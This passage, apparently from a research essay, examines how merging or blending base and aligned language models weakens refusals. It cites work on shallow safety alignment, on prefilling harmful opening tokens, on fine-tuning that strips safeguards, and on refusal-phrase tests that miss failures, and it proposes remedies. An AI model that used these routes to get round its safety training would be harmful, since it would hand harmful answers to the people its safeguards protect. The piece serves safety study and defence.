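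Merging barely changes the WMDP scores, and most of the changes are increases. All nine Gemma merges score slightly higher than either original model, as seven of them did on MMLU-Pro. The aligned Gemma scores about the same as its base, so alignment had not removed the hazardous knowledge and merging had little to restore. Any protection has to come from the model's refusals, which a multiple-choice test does not measure.

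### Is the base model a safety floor?

Hu and colleagues argue that the base model is a "Safety Floor". They say merging adds no new risk because the base model is already public and any merge is inherently at least as safe.

The paper's results do not quite support its claim about merges. All nine Qwen merges score below the base model on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points, and six of the nine score above it on WMDP. The gaps are small. ToxiGen's usual test set has 940 statements, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, and neighbouring merges are nearly the same model, so the nine results are not independent. The merges are probably about as safe as the base model on these two tests, but this is not guaranteed.

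A bigger problem is that a base model is safe partly because it often fails to do what people ask, including people with bad intentions. At λ = 0.5, the Gemma merge has almost the same ToxiGen score as the base model, but it does more than twice as well on both IFEval and the hardest MATH problems. Hu and colleagues did not test whether its refusals are also as weak as the base model's. If they are, the merge would be considerably more useful for causing harm than the base model.

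Even so, the argument has some force for open-weight models, because a public merge adds little to what someone determined to get harmful answers can already do. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and six training steps raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Such a person could also mix models deliberately to weaken their safeguards.

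It is a poor argument for putting a merge into a product. Chatbot users do not choose between sets of weights, so the relevant comparison for them is with the aligned model that the merge replaces.

Hu and colleagues make this argument only for open models. It does not apply to closed models, because the public has no access to their base versions. A company that mixed the base version into its product, perhaps behind a creativity slider, would expose behaviour that users could not reach before.

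### How mixing changes refusals

A mixture can also end up between refusing and helping. Liu and colleagues used DeRa to average the logits of Zephyr-7B's SFT and DPO versions, and asked the model how to make a fake credit card. It gave instructions at λ = 0 and advised strongly against the idea at λ = 1. At λ = 1/6, it said it did not condone criminal activity, then offered a general overview of how to do it. A test that looks only for disapproving phrases could count that answer as a refusal. This is a single example, and a pretrained model might behave differently from the SFT model used here, which had already learned to follow instructions.

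The type of average should matter a great deal. Suppose a dangerous prompt has only two possible openings, one that refuses and one that agrees to help. The base model refuses 10% of the time and the aligned model 99.9%. The mixture then agrees to help this often:

| λ | Arithmetic average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 0.25% |
| 0.7 | 27.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 45.1% | 8.7% |

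*Invented example.*

The arithmetic average keeps part of the base model's probability of complying with a harmful request, however strongly the aligned model favours refusal. With the geometric average, a very low probability from the aligned model is nearly enough to rule out an answer, as long as λ is high. This also makes the geometric average worse at recovering good answers, because it suppresses those that alignment training made unlikely by accident along with the harmful ones it was meant to suppress.

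Models with averaged weights would follow the right-hand column if logits changed linearly with the weights. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on this. The study interpolated between the weights of Llama-2-7B and its chat version in 20 steps and tested each merged model on 80 harmful prompts. With the chat template, merged models near the chat model refused as reliably as the chat model did.

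They found the same pattern when they changed the weights of four aligned models in random directions. Safety stayed level within some distance of the original model and then collapsed almost at once, whereas general ability declined gradually. They call the level region a *safety basin*, and it was wider in larger models. The results suggest that a merged model with a small share of base weights might still refuse harmful requests, and that testing one value of λ reveals little about safety at the next.

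However, their method could hide a gradual loss of safety. They used deterministic decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and counted an answer as safe if it contained a typical refusal phrase. In the invented example, the geometric average makes refusal the more likely opening at every λ above 0.24. Deterministic decoding would therefore switch abruptly from refusing to complying once λ fell below that value, even though the chance of a harmful answer under ordinary sampling would have been rising gradually before then. The phrase count also mistook some answers for refusals, because the base model sometimes repeated the safety instructions from the chat template.

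Proxy-tuning nearly eliminated toxic text, but this was tested only at full strength. Liu, Han and colleagues used ToxiGen differently, giving the model a list of hateful statements to see whether it would add another. The 13B Llama 2 base model wrote toxic text 70.4% of the time and the 70B model 67.4%. Adding the logit difference from the 7B pair lowered these figures to 0.1% and 0.0%. A small model's alignment can therefore suppress toxic text in a base model ten times its size. The team varied λ only on TruthfulQA, so we don't know how much toxicity returns at the lower values that would restore diversity.

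### Why the first few tokens matter

Safety training seems to change mainly how a model begins its answers to harmful prompts. Qi and colleagues call this *shallow safety alignment*. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, they found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then started the answers of base models, which had no safety training, with openings like these and let the models continue.

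| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

*Share of answers that were harmful, from Qi and colleagues.*

Starting a base model's response with a few words of refusal was enough to make it nearly as safe as an aligned model. Base models have learned from ordinary documents that text that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to give harmful instructions.

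Conversely, when Qi and colleagues started an aligned model's answer with the first tokens of a harmful one, its rate of harmful answers rose quickly from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. They also found that the KL divergence between the aligned and base models' next-token distributions along harmful answers was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model is not much more likely than the base model to stop it.

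Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data and the reward. Supervised fine-tuning contains no examples of answers that begin to help with a crime and then refuse, because people don't write example answers that way. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces the start of a harmful answer, so it is almost never trained to recover from one.

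Alignment narrows the choice of tokens most at the opening of a response, so the base model adds the most variety where it can also do the most damage to safety. These goals conflict only partly, because people want variety on harmless prompts and refusals on harmful ones. But a mixing rule that ignores the content of the prompt cannot treat the two kinds of prompt differently.

These experiments used models from 2023 and early 2024. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety alignment of current models as shallow, citing the same work. It trains the model to write an assessment of the request and a decision before the answer. This training changes the model's output distribution throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision, so letting the base model write the assessment would be a mistake. Qi and colleagues instead trained on examples that start harmfully and then switch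 to a refusal. This often made the model more robust, and it should also help an aligned model recover from a bad opening written by the base model.

### BACo, conformative decoding and layer replacement

No published refusal test seems to exist for any of these three methods, so the case for concern rests on how they work.

BACo's best router uses the base model most often near the start of an answer. Having the aligned model write the first token gives only limited protection, because the base model may write the second, and "I" can lead to "I can" as easily as to "I cannot". But once the first few words of a refusal are written, the answer would probably remain a refusal, since base models mostly continue refusals safely.

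Wang and colleagues present BACo's lack of extra training as an advantage, partly because training for diversity can compromise safety. Switching to an unaligned model could also compromise safety, and they acknowledge that greater diversity might amplify harmful output. They recommend using BACo with standard content filters and not using it in safety-critical applications.

Conformative decoding partly protects refusals because Peeperkorn and colleagues remove the aligned model's unlikely tokens before averaging the two models. If the aligned model refuses with a probability of 99.9%, a cut at 95% leaves only the refusal, and the base model cannot restore the alternative. This protection fails when the aligned model is less certain. Suppose the aligned model refuses 90% of the time and the base model 10%. Both refusing and agreeing to help then survive the cut, and an equal geometric average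 raises the chance of agreeing from 10% to 50%. Tests should therefore focus on borderline requests. The published experiments used story prompts, which rarely call for a refusal.

Sumita and colleagues warn that their layer-replacement hybrids may lose some safety behaviour because the upper layers come from the base model. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) provides some support for this. It examined the token predictions in layers 16 to 32 of Llama 3.1 8B at the first six positions of an answer. In the aligned model, the later layers predicted refusal words. After harmful fine-tuning without any defence, those layers predicted agreement and program code instead.

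However, keeping the aligned model's upper layers may not be enough. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) compared models before and after safety training, including one pair with the Llama 3.1 8B architecture, and traced refusals to the feed-forward networks and to blocks in the middle of the stack. Selective Layer Restoration replaces middle layers of that architecture (12 to 17). The two findings are compatible if the middle layers detect harmful requests and the later ones produce the refusals. Base layers could then disrupt either step.

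*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a similar split in models that became less safe after fine-tuning on harmless data. It concludes that the models still recognised harmful intent but no longer connected it to a refusal. A hybrid with base layers at the top might fail in the same way.

### Rare harms over many samples

People who want diversity usually draw many answers, which makes rare failures matter more. If each answer is harmful with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful answer among *k* is

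$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The chance over 100 answers is 9.5% when *p* = 0.1% and 63% when *p* = 1%, so a change that would be hard to notice in single answers makes an occasional problem likely. In the invented refusal example, even the geometric average at λ = 0.9 raises this chance from 9.5% to 22%.

This is pass@k applied to harm, and the average failure rate does not determine how many prompts will produce a failure over repeated attempts. A mixture with a 1% chance of failing on every harmful prompt will fail at least once on 63% of them if each is tried 100 times, whereas one that always fails on 1% of the prompts and never on the rest will still fail on only 1%. Mixing is likely to move behaviour towards the first case, because its purpose is to make answers to the same prompt differ. Qi and colleagues note that repeated sampling with varied decoding settings already makes a harmful answer considerably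 more likely, and they attribute this to shallow alignment.

Small tests with one answer per prompt cannot detect such changes. With 80 prompts, as in the safety basin experiments, a model that fails 1% of the time has a 45% chance of a perfect score, and one that fails 0.1% of the time has a 92% chance. A useful test of a mixture would draw many answers to each harmful prompt, at the temperature and λ intended for real use, and compare them with the same number from the aligned model. It should also count refusals of harmless requests, since a mixture could look safe by refusing too much.

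### Possible remedies

Letting the aligned model write the opening has the most direct support. The base models tested by Qi and colleagues were much safer when their answers began with a few words of refusal, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* also found that a refusal prefix substantially reduced harmful answers from models damaged by fine-tuning. A product can't use a fixed refusal prefix, because it would then refuse every request, so the aligned model has to choose the opening. It needs more than one token to do so. In the base-model tests, "I apologize, but I cannot" led to far fewer harmful answers than "I apologize" alone.

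However, aligned openings are also the least varied. The program could instead use the aligned opening only as a test. The aligned model would write about ten tokens, and if these contained a refusal, it would finish the answer alone. Otherwise the program would discard them and start again with the mixture. This would keep the full variety on harmless prompts and would need only a few extra tokens. Nobody seems to have tried it with a base-aligned pair, and it would not catch toxic text that the base model adds to a harmless story.

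An aligned refiner reads the whole draft, so it can catch problems that appear late. In tests by Song and colleagues, the Aligner model made a base model's answers less harmful. A refiner that only corrects errors, as in *BARE*, should preserve the most variety, but it might also correct the errors in a harmful draft instead of rejecting it, so its instructions must explicitly allow it to reject drafts.

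Output filters work with every method of mixing because they check only the finished text. Suppose a mixture gives harmful answers 1% of the time and a filter catches 95% of them. The rate falls to 0.05%, and the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 falls from 63% to 5%, which is lower than for the unfiltered aligned model in the earlier calculation. Real filters tend to miss the same kinds of text repeatedly, so the benefit would be smaller. Filters can also block the unusual but harmless answers that people mix models to get.

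The program might be able to detect a harmful answer before it is finished. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and reads the model's internal state there. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart as the text grew longer, and the inserted tokens gave a much clearer signal than the answer's own words. Methods that blend probabilities already run the aligned model on every token, so they could add this check with little extra computation. It would first need testing on text that a base model partly wrote.

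Developers can also give a merged model more safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to 0% in a model fine-tuned on 100 harmless samples, and that 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Scores on general tests mostly held up. The paper did not measure whether such training narrows a model's answers, which would defeat the purpose of merging.

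The easiest safety measure to add is a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Peng and colleagues found that Llama 2's original safety prompt made all four of their aligned models safer, as well as altered versions of those models within the safety basin. A system prompt probably helps less as the base model's share grows, since models learn to follow system prompts through alignment.
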